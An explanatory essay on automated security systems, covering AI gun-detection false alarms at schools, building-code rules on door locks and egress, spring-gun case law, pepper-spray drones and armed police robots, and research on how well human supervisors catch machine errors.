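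Accounts differ on what the software reacted to. The inspector found that it reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. If the inspector is right, software trained to recognise bags of chips could still mistake a phone or a hairbrush for a gun.

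The inspector found no sign that the software was biased, since it analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. He asks whether the principal would have alerted the police if the boys, who are Black, had been white. The finding about the software does not settle that question, because the principal made the decision to alert the police.

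### Why the alerts need a person

Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. The lawsuit calls the other 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, but in some of those cases the software may have correctly spotted a toy or prop gun that didn't need police. Either way, p, the chance that an alert calls for armed officers, is below 1%, so the limit on C / B is below 1/99.

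That is possible despite a confidence rating of 90% because people so rarely bring guns to school. The inspector counted 9,500 cameras. If they watch thousands of pupils all day, almost none of whom are armed, even a very small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. The rating presumably measures how closely the image resembles a gun, rather than the chance that there is one.

The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. If three people spend two minutes reviewing each one, that takes 72 minutes of staff time a day, which is a small amount of work to keep armed officers away from 12 innocent pupils.

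The district could also ask for a less sensitive system, but then it would miss more guns. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real one is the worst outcome. A camera cannot see a gun in a bag or under a coat at any sensitivity setting. Omnilert's system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

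The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. Investigators had heard that administrators were trained before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance records. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the students are asking the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Training is worthwhile, but people have to remember it under stress, so sending fewer alerts to people who have no decision to make seems more dependable.

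A human check before an alarm can also fail. At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, a ZeroEyes detection system mistook a clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes has its own analysts confirm each detection before it notifies a school or the police, but Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school still went into a "code red" lockdown. The principal later asked parents to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon. Neither the company nor the district has published figures on how often such false alarms happen.

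### Locking people out and locking people in

A false lockdown is frightening, but if the locks only keep outsiders out, they do little more harm than making a visitor wait or delaying a delivery. A lock that keeps people inside can kill them, even if it works exactly as its owner intended.

Most American states and cities base their rules for doors on two model codes, the International Building Code and NFPA 101 (the Life Safety Code). Their basic rule is *free egress*, which means that people inside a building must be able to leave without a key, special knowledge or permission. An access-control system may therefore require a badge to enter, but normally not to leave.

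The fire at the Imperial Food Products chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, shows why the rule exists. On 3 September 1991, fluid from a hydraulic line sprayed near a large fryer and caught fire. Smoke filled the building within minutes, and workers ran to exits that managers had locked, reportedly to prevent theft of chicken. Twenty-five people died and more than 50 were injured. The plant had no sprinklers, and state safety inspectors had never visited it in its 11 years of operation. The owner pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and was sentenced to nearly 20 years.

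Those locks were mechanical, but an electronic lock with the wrong settings would have trapped the workers just as effectively. Until that morning it would have seemed a success, since it would have prevented some thefts and hurt no one. The law has good reason not to leave the choice to the owner, who sees the lock's benefit every week and may never see the harm.

### What a lock does when the power fails

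A *fail-safe* electric lock unlocks when it loses power, and a *fail-secure* one stays locked. An electromagnetic lock is always fail-safe because it holds a steel plate on the door with a magnet that needs current.

A fail-secure lock stays locked when the power fails, but normally only from the outside. On a typical office door, the inside handle pulls back the latch mechanically, so during a power cut the lock keeps thieves out and still lets staff leave. A magnetic lock has no such handle, so people inside depend on the electronics to release the door.

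The building code therefore sets extra conditions for magnetic locks. In one common arrangement, a sensor above the door detects somebody approaching from inside and switches off the magnet. If the sensor loses power, the door must unlock. A marked button within five feet (1.5 metres) of the door must also cut power to the lock without going through the access-control software, and keep the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds. People can then get out even if the computer has crashed or a guard is slow to answer the intercom.

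Fire doors have to stay latched in a fire, because a door that swings open lets smoke into the corridor or the stairs. But people who find smoke in a stairwell may need to get back onto another floor. The usual solution is a lock that releases the handle without releasing the latch, so the door is unlocked but stays shut until somebody turns the handle.

### Fifteen seconds at the door

The codes allow one limited exception to the rule that people must be able to leave immediately. A *delayed-egress* door stays locked for a short time after somebody pushes on it. Shops use these doors against thieves, and care homes use them to keep residents with dementia from wandering into traffic.

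When a person pushes on the door for up to three seconds, an alarm sounds and a countdown starts. The door must open within 15 seconds, or within 30 if the local authority has approved the longer delay. A sign has to explain this. Neither the software nor a guard watching on camera may cancel the countdown. The alarm gives the guard time to walk over, but the door opens whether or not the guard has arrived. Once it has opened, only a person can set the delay again, much as a person has to reset a robot cell.

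For someone walking briskly at 1.6 metres per second, a 15-second delay at an exit door adds as much time as moving the door 24 metres further away. That is acceptable in an office with sprinklers, where the building code lets people walk up to about 90 metres to an exit. It would be much more dangerous in a nightclub, where hundreds of people may push towards the same door. The code generally does not allow delayed egress in theatres and other places where crowds gather.

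A door with a delayed lock must unlock at once when the sprinklers or automatic fire detectors operate, or when the lock loses power. Both rules are needed because a battery may keep the lock working through a power cut, and a fire may cut the power before any detector reacts.

Automatically unlocking a door in response to a fire alarm gives people more freedom, so the calculation is reversed. A shop may lose some stock through the unlocked door if a smoke detector mistakes burnt toast for a fire, but people may die if the system waits for a guard to confirm a real one. L is very large and C is small, so the lock should release without human approval, even if nearly all the system's fire alarms are false.

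But people can also exploit fire alarms. At Westside Middle School in Arkansas in 1998, one of two young gunmen set off the fire alarm, and the pair shot pupils and teachers as they came outside. A thief could pull a fire alarm to open a door. The building code partly accounts for this. It requires delayed-egress doors to unlock when sprinklers or automatic detectors activate, but not when someone uses the manual alarm box on the wall, though a thief can still open such a door by pushing on it and waiting 15 seconds.

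The European standard for electrically controlled exits, EN 13637, gives the supervisor more power. It allows a first delay of up to 15 seconds before the door opens, and a person at a control desk can impose a second delay of up to three minutes. National building rules determine where such delays are allowed. A trained supervisor who can see the door might use the extra time well, for instance to stop a confused patient from leaving. But everyone behind the door then depends on that supervisor to recognise an emergency that the detectors have missed.

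If a lock opens only with a person's approval, the safety of anyone behind it depends on that person being willing and able to open it. Prisons and detention centres routinely rely on such locks because their doors can't simply open when the fire alarm rings. Staff have to release people or move them to another secure area. In March 2023, a fire at a migrant detention centre in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, killed 40 men. Video from inside shows guards walking away from a locked cell as the smoke thickens.

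### Locking down a school

During an attack, unlike during a fire, a school needs its doors locked quickly so that the attacker cannot reach the pupils. An automatic system could lock the outer doors at the first detection and still let people leave from inside. By the formula, this is among the easier responses to justify, because a false alarm would mainly frighten people and disrupt a lesson.

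Locking doors automatically helps less than it seems to. Everyone who is outside when the doors lock is shut out with the attacker. If Allen had really been carrying a gun at Kenwood, his three friends would have been shut out with him. An automatic lock may also save little time. WSB-TV's *School panic button alerts up 31%, safety trend report says* describes an armed person outside a school in Valdosta, Georgia, in September 2025. Someone pressed a button on a wearable badge, and the school was in lockdown 37 seconds later. The figure comes from Centegix, which sells the badges. If it is typical, an automatic lock could save perhaps half a minute, plus the time a person takes to notice the threat.

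Even alarms that people trigger rarely involve weapons. In Centegix's own report, 88% of alerts concerned behaviour such as fights, and 10% were medical. If every press of a badge locked all the school's doors, it might delay an ambulance crew. The badge therefore needs separate signals for requesting help and locking the school.

The most heated dispute is over classroom doors. At Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where a gunman killed 20 children and six adults in 2012, teachers could lock their classrooms only from the corridor, with a key. Afterwards, companies began selling barricade devices, such as steel bars and floor bolts, that block a door from the inside. They are cheap and strong, and teachers can use them without stepping into the corridor. In 2015, Ohio's legislature ordered the state to allow them, over the objections of the state's building-standards board.

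Fire officials and makers of conventional locks object that such a device can break the free-egress rule. A child whose teacher is unconscious may not know how to remove a bolt from the floor, particularly in the dark. Anyone who gets into the room first can also use the device, including an attacker, a bully or an abuser. The man who attacked an Amish school in Pennsylvania in 2006 barricaded himself inside with his hostages, and the gunman at Virginia Tech in 2007 chained the main doors of a building shut before he began shooting.

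Supporters answer that parents fear shootings more than fires, and that deadly school fires have become very rare in the United States. Such fires are rare partly because of the rules that supporters want to relax. Connecticut's commission on Sandy Hook also reported that it knew of no case in which an active shooter had broken through a locked classroom door. If an ordinary lock already keeps a shooter out, a stronger barricade adds little protection, and its risks remain.

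Since its 2018 edition, the building code has allowed an arrangement that largely satisfies both sides. A teacher can lock the classroom door from inside, anyone in the room can open it with an ordinary handle, and staff or police can unlock it from the corridor with a key or equivalent. Access from the corridor matters because rescuers may need to get in. In Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, police waited 77 minutes before confronting a gunman in two classrooms, and their commander spent part of that time looking for keys to a door that was probably unlocked.

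Electronic locks can secure every classroom at once when somebody presses a button in the office. They should lock only the corridor side of each door, so that people inside can still open it. A pupil who was in the toilet when the doors locked would be shut out, and the system could not distinguish her from the attacker, but a teacher who recognised her voice could let her in.

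## Why may a security system not use force by itself?

A security system that uses force is designed to hurt people, whereas an alarm or a lock may hurt someone by mistake. Courts have dealt with a simple example, the *spring gun*, for about two centuries. It is a firearm that goes off when somebody touches a tripwire or opens a door, with nobody there to watch. Judges and legislators in England and the United States now forbid it in almost all circumstances, and their reasons apply fairly directly to newer machines.

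### From a nut wood to a garage

English judges at first tolerated spring guns if the owner gave notice of them. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man went gathering nuts in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns. The man knew about the guns, but he stepped on a wire and one of them wounded him. According to *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut decision of 1840, the owner won, although everyone accepted that the law would not have let him use a dangerous weapon if he had been there in person.

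The decision caused an outcry, and Parliament reversed it seven years later. Hungry people had trespassed to find food after the Napoleonic Wars, and landowners had responded with guns and traps, according to the Court of Appeal's *Cockburn, R v* (2008). North Herts Museum's *man traps and spring guns at burymead* reports that these sometimes injured the landowners and their staff. The 1827 Act made it a crime to set a spring gun, a man-trap or any similar "engine" designed to kill or cause grievous bodily harm. Section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861* later replaced it and is still in force. Both Acts exempt devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

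The court decided *Bird v Holbrook* in 1828, but the shooting happened before the Act. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he ran wires across the garden to a spring gun and put up no notice. Bird, who was 19 according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee. The court ruled for Bird. One judge, Burrough, reasoned that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in Ilott, relied more on the missing notice, which he thought showed that Holbrook had set the gun to injure trespassers rather than to keep them out.

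English prosecutors rarely use section 31, but they used it against Nigel Cockburn. He had welded about 20 four-inch nails to a piece of steel and hung it in his shed so that it swung down when somebody opened the door. An army officer lawfully investigating the property pushed the door open with an arm across his face, and a nail went into the arm. Cockburn argued that his device was not an "engine" because only gravity moved it, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The court did not overturn an earlier decision that bare wires were not a mechanical contrivance and so fell outside the section. In that case, a man had wired a French window to give his wife a severe electric shock. A guard robot has moving parts, so one that could cause grievous harm would probably fall within section 31.

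The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse several miles from their home. For ten years intruders had broken its windows and taken household goods, despite boards and "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 the couple tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward Briney first aimed at stomach height, then, at his wife's suggestion, lowered the barrel to hit the legs. He said he set the trap because he was "mad and tired of being tormented". Nobody could see the gun from outside, and the couple posted no warning about it.

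Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol-station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and never fully recovered. He pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and was fined $50. He then sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages.

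The Iowa judges upheld the award. They approved the trial judge's instruction that owners may defend property with reasonable force but may not kill or seriously injure a trespasser to do so. A spring gun would be justified only against someone committing a violent felony or one punishable by death, or endangering a life, and breaking into an empty house was none of these. The court did not decide whether a thief should receive punitive damages, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point at trial. One judge dissented, partly because both owners had said they only wanted to frighten intruders and the jury had not been clearly told to decide whether this was true. Many people sided with the Brineys, but Iowa's legislature narrowly rejected a bill that would have allowed deadly force to defend property.

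*People v. Ceballos* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of California, was a criminal case about a trap gun in an inhabited building. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage, sometimes slept in the garage, and kept about $2,500 worth of property there. After finding pry marks on the doors, he mounted a loaded pistol that would fire if a door opened several inches. Two unarmed boys, aged 15 and 16, came while he was out. When the older one pulled the door open, the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the court unanimously upheld the conviction.

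### How well the reasons for the ban hold up

Both courts held that human life and limb are worth more than property. Getzler explains in *Use of Force in Protecting Property* that the common law has still long let people use limited force against a criminal who threatens property. The courts' principle explains why the Brineys lost, but it has little to do with automation, since Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot Katko himself. It also does not protect an intruder who has come to kill somebody.

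Another reason is that a device cannot identify who set it off. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, pointed out that a spring gun shoots lawful visitors and thieves alike, and that even a watchdog recognises only the most frequent visitors. The Californian judges worried about children, firefighters and police officers. In Virginia, a spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the door of a shoe-repair shop. In Missouri, another killed a 17-year-old breaking into a soft-drink stand that held less than six dollars' worth of goods.

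Better sensors weaken this objection somewhat. A camera can often distinguish a child from an adult or detect a firefighter's helmet. But a picture can't show that the owner phoned ten minutes ago to give a cashier permission to come back for her keys. A system can also misread what is visible, as when software at Kenwood High School mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

A device also cannot warn, judge or relent in the way a person can. An owner normally has to tell an intruder to leave before using any force. The Supreme Court of California wrote that someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". A modern system can play a recorded warning and wait, but it would still have to interpret what the intruder did next. Someone who does not leave may be deaf, drunk, too frightened to move or unable to understand the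 language of the recording.

Even a guard with ordinary judgement can prevent some injuries to harmless people. Suppose 20 intruders all behave in a way that looks dangerous, but five of them are harmless. A device that reacts to the behaviour injures all five. If a guard recognises that three of the five are harmless, only two harmless people get hurt. Guards also panic and misjudge people, so the improvement may be smaller, and a badly trained guard could be worse than no guard. But a guard may notice something that the device's designer did not think of.

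The last reason is that nobody can undo the harm. A guard who finds that the cashier set off the alarm can switch off the siren and apologise. If a spring gun has shot her, learning who she is doesn't undo the injury. Irreversible harm alone cannot justify the ban, because excavators can also kill by accident and are still legal. But a spring gun maims or kills when it works as designed, so every mistake about a person's identity causes permanent harm.

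Two of these reasons, that a device cannot recognise people and that it cannot judge or relent, could weaken as machines improve. The other two would remain. Even a system that recognised every burglar perfectly should not shoot a man for stealing fruit jars. The case is harder when an intruder really is about to kill someone, because then the objection to an automatic weapon is almost entirely that it might make a mistake.

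### May a device do what its owner could lawfully do?

Ceballos argued that he would have been allowed to shoot a burglar if he had been at home, so he was also allowed to set up a pistol to do it in his absence. American courts have used this reasoning both to restrict spring guns and to excuse their use.

*State v. Moore*, decided in Connecticut in 1863, held that an owner may not protect property with deadly devices where he could not lawfully kill in person. An Alabama court applied the same comparison in the owner's favor in 1909, when it refused damages to a burglar whom a spring gun had shot as he tried to enter a store. A court in Washington, D.C., likewise excused a man whose gun had killed a thief in his goose house, because the goose house was part of the home.

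The law may forgive an owner who is present and reasonably mistakes a harmless intruder for a dangerous one. In 1921, South Carolina's highest court denied this excuse to owners who rely on a spring gun, so the force is excused only if the intruder really is dangerous. Bohlen and Burns agreed with the court, because a person who claims self-defence must have actually believed in the danger, and a device has no beliefs. Under this version of the rule, anyone who armed a security robot would bear the risk that it would mistake a cleaner, tenant or police officer for a dangerous intruder.

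California's judges rejected the excuse altogether for criminal cases. They reasoned that a criminal law should let people know beforehand what they may do, but under the excuse, whether a spring gun was lawful would depend on whether a murderer or a child opened the door. They also thought "burglar" was too broad. In California, a person who walks into a shop meaning to steal something commits burglary, and it would be absurd to let a store detective kill him for it.

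Ceballos would have lost even under the excuse, because nobody was at home for the boys to threaten. He cited an earlier case in which a café owner had hidden inside his café, shot a burglar without warning and escaped liability. The court answered that the café owner had been on the premises. Deadly force becomes lawful when a person is in danger, but owners most want automatic protection for buildings with nobody inside. A company that replaces its night guard with a robot also removes the person whose danger might have justified the force. Self-defence does not justify force by the robot either, because an attack on it only damages property.

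Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, asks whether an owner could use security robots to injure thieves, and looks to *Katko* for an answer. If the building is empty, the answer is almost certainly no. The principle the Iowa judges adopted covers any force likely to cause death or serious harm, whether a wire or a camera triggers it.

The case for automatic force is strongest in an occupied house at night, which English law still exempts. Bohlen and Burns compared the householder to a man who fires at a murderous attacker and accidentally hits a bystander. They suggested that a court might forgive the householder in the same way, but they found no decision that had done so. The comparison is also weak because a person moving around a house at night is much more likely to be a teenager coming home late than a murderer.

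### Deterrence and the price of a leg

The Brineys' supporters had a reasonable complaint, because police could not watch an empty farmhouse, a guard would have cost more than the house's contents, and for ten years boards and signs had failed to keep intruders out. A spring gun is cheap, and if thieves believe it is there, it may deter them without ever firing. *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (Posner, 1971) discussed the subject in an economics journal while the Brineys' appeal was still pending. In purely economic terms, a spring gun is worthwhile if the thefts it prevents cost more than the injuries it causes.

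Katko's medical bills and lost earnings came to about $3,579, and the theft he admitted involved less than $20. The gun would have had to prevent at least 179 such thefts to cover those costs, and at least 1,000 to cover the $20,000 that the jury awarded for his injuries. The Brineys had probably not suffered anywhere near that many in ten years of break-ins.

The calculation comes out differently for valuable goods. Preventing a single $50,000 warehouse burglary would be worth more than Katko's whole award. Anyone who still objects to the gun has to say that people may not buy the right to shoot off a thief's leg at any price, which is roughly what the courts held. Anyone who defends the gun on economic grounds also has to compare it with an alarm, a camera or a stronger door, and not just with doing nothing. Those alternatives are much better than they were in 1967.

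A spring gun deters only people who know about it. The Brineys hid theirs, so it could not deter anyone before it shot someone. An owner can put up a warning, as in the nut wood, but Bohlen and Burns saw little merit in the idea that a warned trespasser has accepted the injury. The trespasser hopes to avoid the wire, and an owner does not gain the right to shoot trespassers by announcing that he will. A ban on spring guns would also weaken the warnings, because thieves who know the guns are illegal have little reason to believe a sign.

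### Spikes, electric fences and fog

Owners may still use barriers that hurt an intruder slightly. Bohlen and Burns found no English or American decision that made an owner pay a trespasser who had cut himself on barbed wire, spiked railings or broken glass on a wall. Strictly, this breaks the rule that a device may do no more than its owner, because a farmer's fence may scratch a harmless walker's arm, though the farmer may not do so himself to keep the walker off a field.

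The two lawyers defended this small exception on practical grounds. The injury is minor, the owner cannot patrol the whole boundary, and people can see the spikes by day and know at night that such fences are common. An owner who uses something unusual should therefore take reasonable steps to warn likely trespassers. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted barbed wire in 1899, when a person hurt while crossing private land argued that the owner should be liable as if he had set a spring gun. The judges replied that barbed wire was well known and widely used.

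The barrier must do no more harm than necessary. Courts held farmers liable for loosely strung barbed wire that entangled cattle, and Massachusetts banned barbed wire less than six feet above the ground beside public pavements. These conditions do not remove all risk to innocent people. In Pennsylvania, a pedestrian slipped on ice, put out his hand and impaled it on a spiked railing. He lost his case because the railing was lawful and the accident very unlikely.

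A fixed spike also leaves the intruder in control, since he can see it, touch it cautiously and climb down. Cockburn's nails might have been lawful along the top of a wall, but he made them swing at whoever opened a door. The Court of Appeal drew the same distinction between defensive measures, such as spiked fences, and aggressive devices meant to cause really serious harm.

An electric fence is harder to classify because it looks like ordinary wire until somebody touches it. Steady mains current is especially dangerous because it can clench the victim's hand so that they cannot let go. Fence energisers send short pulses instead. The international standard for them, IEC 60335-2-76, broadly limits each pulse to 10 milliseconds and 5 joules, measured with a standard load, and requires about a second between pulses. The wire is therefore live for at most about 1% of the time, and a person has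 nearly a second to pull away. Rules for security fences commonly add warning signs and an ordinary fence on the public side, so that a passing child cannot touch the live wire. Some places do not allow electric security fences. The man who wired his French window to the kitchen light had none of these protections, so his wires could have killed his wife.

Security fog is an active response that a system may usually start by itself. After a detection, a machine heats a liquid, typically glycol and water, and fills the room with thick white fog within seconds, so a burglar can no longer see what to steal. The fog affects a cleaner as much as a burglar, but it is not meant to injure anyone, and opening the windows clears it. In 1857, English judges were similarly tolerant of a tripwire that set off a loud explosion. The explosion knocked a man down and slightly injured his face, but the judges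 found no evidence that the device was designed to cause grievous harm.

Fog can still hurt people indirectly. Someone may fall down the stairs or be unable to find the way out, and the fog can set off smoke detectors or make a real fire harder to notice. A careful installer therefore aims the fog at the stock and away from stairs, keeps the exits unlocked from inside, and tells the fire service about the system. A court would be unlikely to excuse an owner who filled a crowded shop with fog.

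### Drones in school corridors

None of these barriers would stop a gunman in a school. Because he threatens lives, the principle that life outweighs property does not rule out force against him. The remaining objection to letting a system use force by itself is that it might hit the wrong person. Several American schools are testing drones that can use force inside buildings, but a person decides whether they do.

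The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* lists at least nine schools for 2026: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. In July, Georgia had not yet finished choosing its five. The manufacturer, a start-up in Austin, Texas, appears in news reports as both Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense. The first school, Deltona High School in Florida, has about 1,700 students. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school planned to install 39 pizza-sized drones in armoured boxes in its corridors.

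The drones cannot launch themselves. A teacher presses a panic button or uses an app, which alerts a control room in Austin. Pilots there, some of them professional drone racers, fly the drones over the internet using the drones' cameras and a 3D model of the school. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), the company aims to launch within five seconds, steer a drone towards the attacker within 15 seconds and stop him within a minute. Its staff decide during the emergency whether to fly, switch on the lights and sirens, or spray or ram the attacker.

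In *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025), the chief executive, Justin Marston, describes the order of escalation. The drone first sounds a siren and broadcasts an order to drop the gun, lie down and surrender. If the person refuses, the pilot covers him in pepper spray. If he still does not stop, the pilot flies a drone into him at 50 or 60 miles per hour.

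Marston compares the impact to a blow from a baseball bat and says the attacker "probably" doesn't die. The drone weighs 2.5 pounds (1.13 kilograms). At 60 miles per hour (27 metres per second) it carries about 410 joules, roughly three and a half times as much as a baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour. The comparison is rough because the drone is made partly of plastic and would spread the blow over a larger area. Still, the company's description of the drones as "non-lethal" seems too confident for an object that may hit someone in the head or throat. A pupil could suffer a similar injury if the pilot chose the wrong person.

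The arrangement meets many of the objections to spring guns. The pilot can see the attacker, warn him, wait for an answer and break off. The mildest responses also come first, so a pilot who launches on a false report can discover the mistake before anyone gets hurt. This matters because there is little time to check a report. At Kenwood, three officials needed about two minutes to reject one picture, and Marston himself says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds.

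The company's method of checking reports is less convincing. It relies on school police officers and local police to confirm the threat, and its staff listen to how the caller sounds. Khristof Oborski, who directs its tactical operations, told The Colorado Sun that a frantic, screaming caller is a strong sign that the alarm is real. But a teacher who has mistaken a toy for a gun may also scream, and one hiding from a real gunman may whisper. The pilot should respond to a call by checking the camera, and use force only if it shows a threat.

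Nobody has shown that the drones work in an attack. The company has tested them in simulations, but no school has used them in a real shooting. Florida plans to count violent incidents at its three schools, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. These data will not show whether the drones save lives, because school shootings are too rare. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May. If the year ended with 30, spread evenly over roughly 100,000 public schools, nine schools would together average one such shooting about every 370 years. A year without a shooting at Deltona would therefore be almost no evidence that the drones work.

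The trials could produce useful evidence about mistakes if the schools published how often staff pressed the button, how often a drone took off, and how often its pilot found no threat. The schools could also run unannounced drills with actors, including some in which the person holding the gun is a plain-clothes officer. Florida's legislators do not seem to be waiting for the results, since the state approved another $564,000 for the following school year before Deltona's drones had been used.

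Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school-safety consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker, especially if a teacher has raised a false alarm. Michael Dorn, a consultant who testifies in trials about school shootings, told Blad that attackers move quickly and several teachers may press their buttons at once, so the pilots may fly to a place the gunman has already left.

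Closed doors also limit the drones, which cannot fly through them but carry lances that can break some windows. Marston says the massacre in Uvalde inspired the project, but the gunman there was inside classrooms. If the door was closed, a drone would have had to wait in the corridor with the police until somebody opened it, or find a window it could break. The drones would help most against an attacker who is still in a corridor, because the locked doors that protect pupils from him would also keep the drones out if he were already in a classroom.

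Other critics object to the cost. Leasing the equipment costs about 50 cents per square foot a year, or about $100,000 for a school of 200,000 square feet. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, asks what schools will go without to pay for it. Dorn would first ask whether a school has practised its lockdown procedures and trained its staff. Marston agrees that schools need these things too, but says they don't replace the drones, just as fire drills don't replace sprinklers. The comparison is weaker because the drones have no record comparable to that of sprinklers in real fires.

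Matt Johnson, who chairs Florida's Libertarian Party, told Prieur that drones capable of force expand the state's power over children and could spray them by mistake. It is also unusual for a private company's employees in another state to decide whether to use force on somebody in a school. A police officer who sprays the wrong pupil faces an established system of discipline and complaints. Schools should settle in the contract who investigates when a drone pilot does the same, and who compensates the pupil.

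### Armed police robots and the Taser drone

Some people object to police robots using deadly force even when a person controls them, as a dispute in San Francisco showed in 2022. On 29 November, the city's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police kill with remotely controlled robots carrying explosives. Dallas police had done this in 2016 to a gunman who had murdered five officers. The San Francisco policy covered only extreme cases in which lives were at risk and officers had no better option, and a small number of senior officers would have had to approve each use. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, prohibited deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

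San Francisco's policy would have left the decision to use force to a person. Its supporters could argue that an officer operating a robot from a safe distance has more time to wait than one who is under fire. Opponents feared that this distance would make killing easier, and that police would come to use the robots in less extreme cases. The first version of the policy lasted only a week, so neither prediction was tested.

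The other dispute concerned Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. Shortly after the Uvalde shooting, it announced a remotely operated drone with a Taser for use against school attackers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Axon halted development in 2022 after members of its ethics board resigned en masse, fearing that the drone would stun innocent students or that hackers would take it over.

The drones at Deltona revive the idea, with pepper gel in place of the stun gun that Axon proposed. Both of the ethics board's worries still apply. A hacker who broke into the control link could fly dozens of drones at pupils, and the pilots' good judgement could not prevent it. A switch at the school that cuts the drones' power would be a sensible precaution if staff could reach it. Cutting the power might drop a drone on somebody's head, but a drone falling from a corridor ceiling would be much less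 dangerous than one ramming into people.

### From siren to lethal force

The table orders security responses roughly by how much harm they can do. The last column follows the law where it is settled. For drones and stun weapons, it is inferred from the reasons courts gave against spring guns, and a legislature could decide otherwise.

| Response | Can anyone undo it? | Does it distinguish between people? | Who must decide? |
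|---|---|---|---|
| Siren and lights | Yes, by switching them off | No | The system may act alone |
| Locking a door from the outside | Yes, if people inside can always leave | Only by badge or key | The system may act alone |
| Security fog | Mostly; the air clears, but somebody may have fallen | No | The system may act alone if the owner has kept the exits safe |
| Spikes and barbed wire | Mostly; small cuts heal | No | The owner, when putting up a visible barrier |
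| Electric fence with limited pulses | Usually; the shock is brief, but a fall may injure | No | The owner, when installing it with signs and within the legal limits |
| Pepper spray from a drone | Mostly; the effects usually wear off | Only as well as the pilot can see | A person, at the time |
| Stun weapon or ramming drone | Not reliably; either can cause lasting injury | Only as well as the operator can see | A person, at the time, and only against a serious threat |
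| Lethal force | No | A spring gun does not; a person may | A person, at the time, and only to protect life |

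## How well do people perform as supervisors?

Both the machinery rules and the limits on security systems leave some decisions to a person, on the assumption that the person will be watching and act in time. Experiments since the 1940s show that supervisors often do neither. A machine that is usually right can even make them worse at noticing its errors.

### Waiting for a rare event

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before missing too many. The psychologist Norman Mackworth sat military volunteers in front of a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second, and 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps at once. The volunteers had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each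 later half hour, and they responded more slowly as time went on. Noyes recounts the experiment in a short history of human supervision.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught about seven jumps in ten at the end. But those jumps came every two and a half minutes on average, while the supervisor of a driverless excavator may wait months before its detector misses somebody.

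People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped searching sooner, though they were not especially tired.

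### When the machine helps with the watching

Most supervisors get alerts from the machine, so they do not have to notice everything themselves. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested how such help affects people's own monitoring. Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while monitoring gauges and a map. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

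Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistake by checking the gauges or the map.

The students knew that the aid could fail. On average they estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Telling supervisors that a detector is imperfect therefore seems insufficient.

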